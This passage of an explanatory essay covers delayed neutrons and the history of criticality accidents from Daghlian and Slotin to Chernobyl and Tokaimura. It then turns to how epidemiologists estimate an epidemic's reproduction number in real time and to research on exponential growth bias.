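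Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, credit Fermi with first pointing out that delayed neutrons were to be expected. They looked for them by quickly removing the radium from their neutron source 50 times and watching an oscilloscope for 15 seconds each time. In more than 12 minutes of watching, they saw two pulses, which might have been noise, compared with 45 a minute with the radium in place. They concluded that delayed neutrons must be far fewer than prompt ones. With the modern value for the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, they would have seen three or four pulses at most.

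Roberts saw the use of his discovery almost immediately. By his own later account, he spent a few days on a Florida beach that March with his brother Walter, discussing how to build a pile and how the delay would leave "ample time for control". Walter wrote patent applications for the pile and its controls and took them to his employer, the electronics company RCA, which was not interested. Credit for publishing the idea goes to Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in the Soviet Union, who noted the importance of delayed neutrons for control in 1940, more than two years before the Chicago run.

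The Chicago project needed measurements of delayed neutrons. Smyth quotes a report of 15 May 1942 by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, who placed a hollow shell holding 106 pounds of uranium oxide near the target of the university's cyclotron. They bombarded it for between one second and 20 minutes, shut off the beam, and filmed the dials of a neutron counter as the count fell. From about forty runs they identified half-lives of 57, 24, 7 and 2.5 seconds, close to those of the four slowest groups in modern tables. They estimated that 1.0 ± 0.2 percent of the neutrons were delayed.

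The 1942 figure for the delayed share was too high by about half, an error on the unsafe side because it made the margin look wider than it was. Smyth's conditions for an easily controlled pile were a k of no more than 1.01 with every control removed, and no single rod able to change k by more than 0.002. By the 1942 figure, a pile at the first limit with all its controls out would have been almost exactly at prompt critical. By the modern figure, it would have been well past prompt critical, even allowing for the few extra delayed neutrons from uranium-238. The limit on each rod was the better protection, because by either figure a critical pile would have stayed below prompt critical when one rod was pulled. Even with every control strip out, Fermi's own pile used less than a tenth of the true margin.

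## Criticality accidents

Fermi stayed far inside his safety margin, but some people who later worked with chain reactions used theirs up by accident. Engineers call an unintended chain reaction a criticality accident, and a sudden rise in power an excursion. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidents between 1945 and 1999. Thirty-eight of them, with 12 deaths, happened in experiments and small reactors, where specialists brought material close to critical on purpose. The other 22, with nine deaths, happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where nobody wanted a chain reaction and few workers knew much about them. The review leaves out large power reactors, including Chernobyl.

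### Two accidents with one plutonium sphere

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one raised k, and neutron counters showed him how close the assembly was to critical. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the counters that it would make the assembly supercritical. He drew back his hand, and the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had already received about 510 rem of radiation. Without treatment, 400 to 500 rem kills about half of those who receive it, and Daghlian died the next month.

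The counters correctly warned Harry Daghlian in time, and he acted on the warning. But he was holding the brick above the plutonium, so dropping it could only add reactivity. If he had been raising it from below, it would have fallen away from the sphere. The brick weighed 4.4 kilograms, less than two percent of the finished reflector.

Nine months later Louis Slotin used the same sphere to show several colleagues how to build a critical assembly. He was lowering a half-shell of beryllium over it, with one edge resting on the lower shell and the other on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

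McLaughlin and colleagues calculate that Slotin's assembly had an excess reactivity of about ten cents. They must mean ten cents above prompt critical, because a smaller excess could not have produced so many fissions so fast. They think he separated the shells in less than half a second. If a neutron generation in the sphere lasted a hundred-millionth of a second, the main burst took about 0.0002 seconds, so his quick reaction cut short only the fissions that followed.

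Neither accident damaged the sphere. Daghlian's, the larger of the two, released about enough heat to bring a litre of water to the boil. In each accident, heat stopped the growth in power before either man could, but the radiation killed them both.

### How an excursion ends

Fission heats the material around it, and heat usually lowers k. Metal expands, so more neutrons escape through the surface. In a solution, fragments of split nuclei also break up water molecules, and the gas forms tiny bubbles that push the liquid apart. Where water slows the neutrons, boiling it away leaves fewer slow neutrons to cause fission. Warming also makes uranium-238 nuclei vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, leaving fewer to split uranium-235. This is called the Doppler effect.

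A simple model covers all these cases by assuming that k falls in proportion to the energy released. Suppose that an excursion starts with a reactivity x above prompt critical. After it has released an energy E, the excess is x − bE, where b measures the strength of the feedback. With a prompt generation time Λ, and leaving out the delayed neutrons, the power P changes at the rate

dP/dt = ((x − bE)/Λ) P

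Since P is the rate at which E grows, dividing both sides by P gives dP/dE = (x − bE)/Λ, and adding up from zero gives

P = (xE − bE²/2)/Λ

Power peaks when E reaches x/b, where the reactivity has dropped back to prompt critical. Power returns to zero when E reaches 2x/b, with the reactivity as far below prompt critical as it started above. The total energy does not depend on the generation time. If generations are ten thousand times shorter, the peak is ten thousand times higher and the burst ten thousand times briefer. In KEWB, a series of American experiments with uranium solutions, each degree of warming reduced the reactivity by about two cents. By the model, if such a solution started ten cents above prompt critical, the burst would end after the solution had warmed by about 10 °C.

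The model breaks down when the feedback is too slow. Physicists at Los Alamos used Godiva, a nearly solid ball of uranium metal, to produce deliberate bursts. At four or five cents past prompt critical, power rose so fast that the metal released energy before it could expand, and the energy grew faster than in proportion to x. At ten or eleven cents, shock waves began to damage the structure. Solutions can go much further past prompt critical, and the KEWB team took theirs more than five dollars past it.

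The TRIGA research reactor, which General Atomics designed in the 1950s, uses prompt feedback. Its fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, which puts much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons inside the fuel, where it heats up with the fuel immediately. Hot hydrogen gives energy back to the neutrons, which makes them less likely to cause fission. Operators at many universities deliberately pulse these reactors. Compressed air shoots a control rod out of the core, which typically takes the reactor a dollar or two past prompt critical. Its power climbs to around a thousand megawatts and falls back within a few hundredths of a second, before any rod goes back in.

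### SL-1 and steam explosions

A reactor that stops its own chain reaction can still explode. SL-1, a small boiling-water power reactor in Idaho, did so on 3 January 1961, while three men were reassembling its control-rod drives after a maintenance shutdown. According to evidence the review calls circumstantial but convincing, someone pulled the central rod out by hand as fast as he could, for unknown reasons.

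Power then grew by a factor of 2.7 about every four thousandths of a second. At that rate, it takes a tenth of a second to rise from one watt to the peak of 20,000 megawatts. The hot fuel flashed the water around it into steam. Expansion and steam ended the chain reaction, but the explosion threw the whole reactor vessel about nine feet up and killed all three men, two of them instantly.

No instrument could have given SL-1's crew a useful warning, because a single hand movement took the reactor from safely shut down to past prompt critical. With all its rods in, the reactor was about three percent below critical, so the central rod must have changed k by more than 0.03. That is at least fifteen times the limit of 0.002 per rod that Smyth gave for an easily controlled pile.

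Engineers had already destroyed a reactor of this general kind in a deliberate test. In 1954 they ejected a control rod from BORAX-I, an experimental reactor also in Idaho, expecting a burst of 80 megajoules that would melt about four percent of the fuel plates. The burst released 135 megajoules and caused a steam explosion that threw a 2,200-pound rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air. The chain reaction had ended before the explosion.

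In the later Spert tests, a good model of the chain reaction failed to predict an explosion. The engineers subjected a similar core to a series of increasingly sharp bursts. In two tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds, some fuel plates bent and a little fuel melted, roughly as the earlier results implied, and nothing suggested that the engineers could not extrapolate further. In the next test, at 3.2 milliseconds, the chain reaction again behaved almost exactly as predicted and shut itself down. About 15 milliseconds later the core blew apart, because nearly molten plates had passed their heat all at once to the thin layers of water between them. The earlier bursts had been too mild to set off this effect, so the engineers had no data on it. When they replaced the core with one of uranium oxide rods, in which the Doppler effect is strong, they twice tried to destroy it with even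 shorter periods and failed.

A reactor just past prompt critical does not necessarily explode. The outcome depends on how far the reactor goes past that point, whether feedback lowers k and how quickly, and whether the released heat can reach something that turns to gas.

### Chernobyl's reversed feedback

The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. If it boiled, it absorbed fewer while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so k rose. Engineers call this a positive void effect (voids are steam bubbles). In the model above, it makes b negative, so each unit of energy released speeds up the growth.

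*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, reports that losing all the cooling water would have added four to five dollars of reactivity with the fuel in its normal operating state. The design documents had described this void effect as negative. At normal power, the warming of the fuel counteracted the effect of the steam and kept the total feedback negative. But the total feedback varied with the power level, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains, and it had turned positive by the night of 26 April 1986.

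That night the operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly run the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Power had earlier fallen almost to zero, and xenon, the absorber that had stopped the Hanford reactor in 1944, was building up. To keep the reactor going, they withdrew most of the control rods. The rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and the reactor was below that limit. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The IAEA's advisers think the operators probably did not know the size of the reserve at the time.

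They also did not know that the emergency shutdown could raise power. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully out, there was 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, graphite replaced this water and added reactivity at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully into the seven-metre core, so at a steady speed they would have covered the first 1.25 metres in about three seconds.

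According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the test began at 1:23:04 a.m., and an operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel burst and made more steam, which raised power further. Nuclear Engineering International reproduces a note in the operating log that records severe shocks and control rods that stopped before they were fully in. Experts still disagree about whether boiling started the surge as the pumps slowed, before anyone pressed the button, or whether the rods themselves set it off. The IAEA's advisers declined to choose between these explanations because several design weaknesses could have started much the same accident.

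Either way, the alarms came far too late, because the rods took 18 seconds to go in. There had been a much earlier warning in 1983, when engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rods' reversed effect. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes to the rods, but made none. He also recommended limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but no plant adopted them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

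In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the operators for an improbable series of violations, and the IAEA's advisers accepted this account. Six years later the advisers withdrew much of it. The operators had broken the rule on the rod reserve, but no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power. An account from the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International says that plant staff saw the reserve as a way to balance power across the core, and that the documentation did not mention the rods' reversed effect. Its author had an interest in saying so, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the operators did not understand why the reserve mattered for safety.

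### Tokaimura and the processing plants

All but one of the 22 processing accidents involved liquids. Water slows neutrons, so a solution can become critical with only a kilogram or so of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A solution also takes the shape of its vessel. A tall, narrow vessel loses so many neutrons through its sides that its contents stay subcritical, but the same liquid may become critical in a wide tank.

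In September 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were dissolving uranium enriched to 18.8 percent. The licence required them to dissolve it in a special vessel, in batches of 2.4 kilograms, and store the solution in narrow columns. The company had already replaced the dissolving vessel with steel buckets in its own instructions, which saved about an hour. The workers then replaced the columns with a wide precipitation tank, because the columns' tap was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles. They poured in four batches on the first day. On the second day, gamma alarms went off when almost all of the seventh batch was in the tank.

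The two men who had been pouring the solution died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. The solution had probably passed prompt critical for a moment. Negative feedback from heat and gas bubbles then stopped the growth in power, but only brought the solution back to around critical, so the chain reaction continued for almost twenty hours. The first burst accounted for only about two percent of all the fissions. Water in the cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back in, and teams working in short shifts had to drain it from outside the building.

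The workers had unknowingly repeated Fermi's approach to critical by adding equal amounts of material to one vessel. A neutron counter beside the tank, with its inverse count plotted after each batch, would probably have shown several batches ahead that they were nearing the threshold. But the plant had no neutron detectors of its own and no criticality alarm, because its licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. Gamma alarms did go off, but they could serve only as a signal to evacuate.

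Similar conditions had existed in the earliest plant accident, at the Soviet Mayak complex in 1953. The rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium in a vessel, but staff ignored the limit. The log listed the receiving vessel as empty when it was not, so it ended up with 842 grams. The building had no alarm, and one operator learned what was happening when the liquid foamed and he felt the vessel grow hot.

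Engineers who design such plants follow a rule called double contingency, which requires that at least two unlikely, independent changes happen at the same time before an accident becomes possible. McLaughlin and colleagues found no processing accident with a single cause, which seems to support the rule, but the causes were often not independent. At Tokaimura, the batch limit and the narrow columns were meant to be separate protections, but the decision to use the wide tank defeated both. People who did not understand why the limits existed were likely to break several of them together, especially under pressure to work faster. The review found that human choices were the main factor in all the plant accidents and that equipment failure played at most a minor part.

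### Warnings and margins

Instrument readings can also be falsely reassuring. At Vinca in Yugoslavia in 1958, a team was raising the heavy water in a reactor tank step by step, aiming to stay just below critical. After the last step two counters levelled off, as they had after the earlier steps, and the team disconnected a third that was behaving erratically. Fermi had also relied on levelling off as a sign that a reactor was still subcritical. But the two counters had reached their maximum reading, and power was still rising. After five to eight minutes one of the experimenters smelled ozone, which radiation produces in air, and the team shut the reactor down. All six people present had received large doses, and one died.

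Warnings also fail when people do not look at them. In 1952 a Los Alamos team added an eleventh plate to a stack of uranium after two people had independently made an error in the calculation. Their rules required a plot of the inverse count, which would have shown clearly that eleven plates were too many, but nobody had drawn it. The operators controlled the assembly from a distance, so the burst of radiation hurt no one.

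Even a good detector can give warning only if there are neutrons to detect. When few stray neutrons are present, material can pass well beyond critical before a sustained chain reaction starts, and the burst is then larger. French experimenters confirmed this in the CRAC tests by pouring uranium solution into cylinders. With a neutron source in place, the reaction began as soon as the solution became critical, and the first burst was smaller. Adding a weak neutron source therefore makes the threshold detectable earlier.

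Once a system has passed prompt critical, no alarm can prevent the first burst. Alarms have still saved lives, because most of the plant accidents continued after that burst. In solutions, further bursts tend to follow every 10 to 20 seconds, so people who run at once avoid much of the dose. Only measures already in place can prevent the first burst or limit its harm: thick walls, distance, rods too weak to do much harm, or vessels too narrow to go critical.

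Before 1953, nearly all vessels in Soviet plants had unsafe shapes. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. Over the same period the United States and the Soviet Union hired criticality specialists and wrote their first standards, and the accident rate fell from about one a year in each country to about one in ten years. Because these measures came together, the figures don't show how much each contributed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists Tokaimura as the last reported accident anywhere. Plants still need to keep checking even when their vessels have safe shapes. In 1997 a chain reaction started in a set of parallel tanks at a plant in Novosibirsk, and McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that complacency and a failed vessel may both have played a part. The plant had changed its criticality limits 13 years earlier,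 and the regulators did not know.

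## Estimating an epidemic's reproduction number as it happens

Fermi could judge how close his pile was to critical from neutrons that had struck a piece of foil the night before. Epidemiologists cannot measure infections this directly. They learn of an infection days later, if at all, after someone has fallen ill, taken a test and entered the official count. They then have to estimate the reproduction number, R, from that count. In early 2020, research groups that did this for the same new virus got doubling times that differed by a factor of three.

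Because R changes during an epidemic, epidemiologists write R(t) for its value on day t.

### The renewal equation

People who catch a disease today catch it from people infected on earlier days. How much an earlier day contributes depends on how many people caught the disease then and how infectious they are by now. Let I(t) be the number of new infections on day t, and let w(s) be the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after their own. Then

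I(t) = R(t) × [w(1) × I(t−1) + w(2) × I(t−2) + w(3) × I(t−3) + …]

This is the renewal equation. It comes from the study of populations, where a similar sum gives births from the number of parents of each age and their fertility. The shares w(1), w(2) and so on add up to one, and the average delay they describe is the generation time.

Dividing both sides by the bracket gives R(t) as today's infections divided by the sum of past infections weighted by infectiousness. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, built a method on this ratio and released it as free software, including an Excel spreadsheet for people who do not build models.

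Suppose people with an invented disease cause 20 percent of their onward infections one day after catching it, 50 percent after two days and 30 percent after three. On day 4 in the table below, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 140 + 0.3 × 100, or 140. Dividing that day's 280 new infections by 140 gives an R of 2.0.

| Day | New infections | Weighted past infections | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
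| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 78 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 280 | 140 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 396 | 198 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 223 | 279 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 261 | 327 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 226 | 283 | 0.8 |

The first two estimates are too high because the sum leaves out everyone infected before day 1. On day 6 people start staying at home, and R drops immediately to 0.8. New infections still rise from 223 to 261 the next day, because the large group infected on day 5 is at its most infectious. Someone looking only at the counts on day 7 might conclude that staying at home had failed.

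### Working forwards from each case

Nine years earlier, Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, had estimated R by working out how many people each case went on to infect. They were studying the SARS outbreaks of 2003 and knew when each patient's symptoms began, but not who had infected whom. Even 50 cases allow almost 7 × 10⁸² possible networks of infection, so they took the cases in pairs instead. The chance that case j infected case i, compared with every other candidate k, is

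p(i, j) = w(tᵢ − tⱼ) / [sum of w(tᵢ − tₖ) over all other cases k]

where tᵢ is the day on which case i appeared. Adding up these chances over all later cases gives R for case j. In the invented epidemic, anyone infected on day 6 has a 50 percent chance of having caught the disease from someone infected on day 4.

The two methods give different results when conditions change. With the Cori method, R falls from 2.0 to 0.8 overnight. With the Wallinga–Teunis method, R is 1.64 for people infected on day 3, 1.04 for those infected on day 4 and 0.80 for those infected on day 5, because people infected earlier were still passing the disease on when others began to stay at home. Cori and colleagues compare their figure to life expectancy, which statisticians calculate by assuming that present death rates will last. The Wallinga–Teunis figure is like the actual lifespan of people born this year, which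 can't be known until they have all died.

The Wallinga–Teunis method is therefore hard to use during an epidemic. On the evening of day 6, it would give a reproduction number of 0.80 for people infected on day 4 and 0.16 for those infected on day 5, because most of the infections they will cause haven't happened yet. Unless researchers correct for these missing infections, the method always underestimates the reproduction number for the latest days.

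Estimating the reproduction number works well after an outbreak is over. SARS outbreaks in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada differed greatly in size, but Wallinga and Teunis found that each case infected about three others on average before the World Health Organization's alert of 12 March 2003 and about 0.7 after it. When they simulated 10,000 outbreaks with the same properties, 95 percent had between 27 and 2,446 cases, so a small outbreak may reflect luck more than good control. In the same simulations, starting control measures a week later made the average outbreak 2.6 times larger.

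### Infections run ahead of the data

Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, tested the main methods on a simulated epidemic in which R began at 2.0, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 1.15. The Cori method followed even the sudden changes when they supplied every infection on the day it happened, which is much better data than a real epidemic provides. They recommend the method for use during an epidemic.

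The most obvious problem is the reporting lag. From 13 March 2020, the UK told people with symptoms to isolate at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. A patient therefore entered the count only after the incubation period, the days of illness before hospital and the wait for a test result. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that the first two delays together averaged at least nine days in every setting they compared except Singapore, where patients reached hospital in under three days.

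If infections double every three days, they grow about tenfold (2^(10/3)) during a ten-day lag between infection and reporting. When 500 new cases appear in the data, about 5,000 people are catching the virus that day. With a six-day doubling time, infections would grow only 3.2-fold over the same lag. Deaths lag infections by two to three weeks, so with a three-day doubling time, infections would grow 25- to 128-fold before the deaths appear.

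Undercounting widens the gap between reported cases and new infections. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an analysis of the outbreak in Wuhan, estimated that only 5 percent of cases there were identified between 1 and 22 January 2020. If reporting delays also made the daily count ten times too low, there would be about 200 new infections for every case reported that day.

The factor of ten assumes that every case takes exactly ten days to appear. Some results arrive sooner, and in a growing epidemic these come from people infected more recently, who are more numerous. If delays follow a gamma distribution with a mean of ten days and a standard deviation of five, the factor is about six.

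During steady growth, a constant reporting lag does not distort R, because shifting the case curve by ten days leaves its growth rate the same. When R changes, however, a ten-day lag means that today's cases give the R of ten days ago. Researchers often try to correct for this by subtracting from each report date a random delay drawn from the known distribution. Gostic and colleagues show that this is a mistake because it spreads out the estimated infection dates. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus on the same day and their reporting delays have a standard deviation of five days. Subtracting random delays adds to that spread, so the estimated infection dates have a standard deviation of about seven days. A sudden change in R then looks gradual. Moving the whole curve back by the average delay is better because it adds no further spread. Deconvolution also removes the existing spread, but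 it is sensitive to errors in the assumed delays.

### Recent days and nowcasting

Case counts for the most recent days are also too low, because many of the people who fell ill then aren't in the data yet. Suppose that 20 percent of cases appear in the data on the day people fall ill, 50 percent by the next day, 80 percent by the day after that and all of them within three days. If 1,000, 1,260, 1,590 and 2,000 people fall ill on four successive days, the counts at the end of the fourth day will be 1,000, 1,008, 795 and 400. Daily cases will seem to have fallen by 60 percent when they have actually doubled.

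Nowcasting corrects for reporting delays by estimating the reports still to come. The simplest version divides each count by the share of cases normally reported by that stage. If 20 percent are normally reported on the first day, a first-day count of 400 gives 400/0.2, the true total of 2,000. This correction assumes that reporting speed has not changed. If a laboratory backlog cuts the first-day share to 10 percent, only 200 of the 2,000 cases will have been reported, and the nowcast will be 1,000. Full nowcasting models allow for some of this uncertainty. The simplest alternative is to leave out the last few days or mark them as unreliable.

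### Smoothing windows and generation times

Daily case counts vary by chance and dip at weekends, so analysts usually estimate R over a window of several days. Cori and colleagues chose a one-week window for the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore after comparing several lengths. One-day estimates varied too much to show a trend, while four-week windows gave a smooth curve but delayed the estimated date on which R fell below one.

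In their method, precision depends on the number of cases in the window. If infections occur independently, the 95 percent margin is about two divided by the square root of that number, so 100 cases give R to within about 20 percent and 400 cases to within about 10 percent. Superspreading widens the margin. R is hardest to estimate early in small outbreaks with long generation times. They judged that nobody could reasonably have estimated R in the first four weeks of the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, where about 22 days passed between a patient's first symptoms and those of the people that patient infected.

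A window also adds a lag, because the software dates each estimate to the window's last day although the estimate describes the whole window. Gostic and colleagues recommend using the middle day, which gives a more accurate date but leaves no estimate for the last few days.

If the assumed generation time is too long, the estimated R is too far from one, whether cases are rising or falling, and if it is too short, the estimate is too close to one. The doubling-time formula, rearranged, gives R = 2^(T/D), where T is the generation time and D is the doubling time. If cases double every three days, R is 2.0 for a generation time of three days, 3.2 for five days and 6.3 for eight. A mistake in the generation time does not make steady growth look like decline, and its effect is smallest when R is near one.

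The spread of generation intervals matters as well. A third method, based on work by Bettencourt and Ribeiro, implicitly assumes that intervals follow an exponential distribution, which implies no delay between catching a disease and becoming infectious. Its formula would give about 1.8 for a true R of 2.0 in the simulated epidemic. Researchers also rarely observe the generation interval itself, so they usually measure the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infected. The two have the same average but usually different spreads, and for COVID-19 the serial interval is sometimes negative, because some people develop symptoms before the person who infected them.

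### Changing test capacity

If health services always detect the same share of infections, the share can be very small without biasing the estimate of R. Researchers have estimated R for polio from symptomatic cases, which are about one in 200 infections. A change in the share detected can bias the estimate.

Suppose that a steady 10,000 people a day catch a virus, so R is exactly one. If the share detected rises from 5 to 10 percent within a week, daily cases go from 500 to 1,000. With a generation time of five days, R appears to be 1.6. Limited testing can cause the opposite error. If laboratories can confirm only 1,000 cases a day, the count will stay at 1,000 and R will appear to approach one while infections keep doubling.

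Gostic and colleagues warn that no statistical method can estimate R correctly if testing changes and nobody corrects for it. Several websites that published R in 2020 adjusted for the amount of testing. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on testing capacity, but they arrive later and can be biased by other factors, such as a shortage of beds. The software's margins of error don't account for delays and undercounting, so the whole range for R can fall below one when the evidence doesn't support that.

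### Wuhan and the UK

*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early COVID-19 research, found eleven studies that estimated average doubling times between 2.3 and 7.4 days. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists them by author. The estimates published in journals were 6.4, 7.3 and 7.4 days, while those in preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) were 2.9 and 4.6 days.

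The first widely used estimates for Wuhan were an R₀ of 2.2 to 2.7 and a doubling time of six to seven days. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) used individual case reports and domestic travel data to revise the doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.3 days. They estimated R₀ at 5.7, with a range of 3.8 to 8.9. The January analysis that found 5 percent of cases had been identified gave an R₀ of 3.1, with the caveat that improving case reporting might have inflated the figure.

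The shorter doubling time has more support than the higher R₀. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* found doubling times between 1.9 and 3.0 days in China, six European countries and New York State, from both case and death counts. Death counts depend much less on testing. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* found that reported cases in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, doubled every 2.5 days between 20 January and 9 February, but nationwide reporting began only on 20 January, so some of that growth may have come from increased reporting. The R₀ of 5.7 also depends on an assumed serial interval of six to nine days. With a generation time of five days and the same doubling time, the simple formula gives an R₀ of about 3.4.

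An estimate of R₀ can also look reasonable when the growth rate behind it is wrong. Pellis and colleagues point out that one early estimate of 2.2 came from a doubling time of 7.4 days and long generation times borrowed from SARS, but that a doubling time of 3.5 days and shorter generation times could have given the same result. They argue that the growth rate and the lag are more useful than R₀ for deciding when to act. R₀ is still needed to calculate the share of transmission that people must prevent, 1 − 1/R₀, which is 55 percent for an R₀ of 2.2 and 82 percent for 5.7.

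The UK government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was working with a doubling time of five to six days and thought the country was two to four weeks behind Italy. On 20 March 2020 Pellis and his colleagues told the government's modelling group that UK cases were doubling about every three days and that the country was two weeks behind. Public Health England had independently found the same doubling time, and SAGE quickly revised its estimate. Over two weeks, cases grow sixfold if they double every 5.5 days and 25-fold if they double every three.

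The scientists had good reason to believe the faster figure. Before strong measures took effect, confirmed cases across European countries had doubled in just under three days on average, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Hospital and intensive-care numbers in Italy had grown at similar rates. A surge in testing could have exaggerated growth in one country for a few days, but probably not in so many countries at once.

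Estimates of faster growth had been available since January, but other papers kept citing the slower estimates, which came from established groups and leading journals. When Pellis and colleagues submitted their findings to a high-impact journal, the review took a month and the journal rejected the paper as not novel enough.

### Detecting a crossing of one

A health agency that relies on confirmed cases starts nine or ten days behind, and its smoothing window adds to the delay. Suppose that R drops overnight from 2.0 to 0.8 and the agency estimates it from the past seven days, weighted about equally. The estimate falls below one when six of those days come after the drop, so the agency would see that R had fallen below one about two weeks late. If it relied on deaths, the delay would be nearly three to nearly four weeks.

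Experience in 2020 roughly fits this. In the UK and Italy, daily cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days after the first national measure, and in the UK they rose about eightfold in that time. In Hubei, reported cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown of 23–24 January, although infections within households probably kept R up for some of that time.

Much of this delay comes from reporting. For the 1918 epidemic in Baltimore, researchers afterwards collected the dates on which people fell ill, so there was no reporting lag. The weekly estimate of R fell below one on day 43, about three days after the distancing measures that an earlier study credited with the fall. But an R estimate cannot show why R fell. In a Pennsylvania school in 2009, R dropped early in an influenza outbreak, and either the school's closure or growing immunity could have explained it. A more detailed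 analysis favoured immunity.

A rise in R through one is harder to detect because it usually starts when cases are few. With 20 cases a day, a weekly window holds 140 cases and gives R to within about 17 percent, so the agency couldn't distinguish an R of 1.15 from one. That would take about two weeks of cases, plus the reporting lag. Meanwhile, the published figures may still be falling from an earlier wave. A late warning does less harm when R is near one. With the eight-day generation time in the simulated epidemic, infections at an R of 1.15 double about every 38 days and rise by only about 30 percent in two weeks.

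### Better data and newer methods

Random-sample surveys remove the effect of changing test capacity. From spring 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics tested people in randomly chosen households whether or not they felt ill, so a rise in positive results could not come from more people seeking tests. But these surveys count everyone in the sample who tests positive, including people infected weeks before, so the results change more slowly than new infections. They also need large samples. If 1 percent of people are infected, testing 10,000 will find about 100 infections, give or take 20.

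Testing wastewater shortens the lag, because infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they feel ill or get tested. One sample can cover a whole town. The amount of virus shed per person varies, and rain dilutes it, so wastewater is better for tracking whether infections are rising than for counting them.

Faster data can make epidemic control much more effective. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated officials who adjusted restrictions according to case counts. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 percent and the average level of restrictions by about 7 percent. The size of the benefit depends on the model, and real officials respond less consistently than simulated ones.

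Several newer methods deal with particular errors. Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, extended Cori's software to reconstruct daily infections from weekly totals, which are too coarse for the original method when the serial interval is shorter than a week. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *rtestim*, replaced the fixed window with smoothing that adapts to the data, so the estimate can stay steady in quiet periods and still change quickly when R does. *A novel approach to estimating ℛt through infection networks* counts the people each case infected, where researchers can reconstruct who infected whom. Any infection missing from the network lowers the estimate.

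Genetic sequencing can help separate local spread from imported cases. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence*, a study of Los Angeles, estimated R from virus genomes and multiplied it by the share of new cases that came from local transmission. If the genome-based R were 1.1 and 30 percent of new cases were imported, local R would be 0.77. The outbreak would persist only because infections kept arriving from elsewhere, much as neutrons from a source keep a subcritical pile active.

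Many of the older problems remain. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026), a review that Cori co-wrote more than twelve years after her method appeared, still describes the estimation of R during an epidemic as having open problems.

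## Why people underestimate exponential growth

Even with a good estimate of the doubling time, most people underestimate the growth it implies. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, gives the example of an empty Olympic swimming pool. Someone puts in one drop of water, and the number of drops doubles every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5 percent full, and a minute later it overflows. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth "exponential growth bias" and have studied it since the 1970s.

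### Extrapolating a series of numbers

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on how people estimate exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as yearly figures for pollution, and asked them to predict the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the pattern leads to about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

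The answers fitted a rule in which people multiplied by a constant factor each year, but the factor was too small. If the true factor is e^b, theirs was αe^(βb), with α at one or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. In the pollution series, b is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the participant's factor is only 1.22, so their estimate grows from 148 to about 400 in five years.

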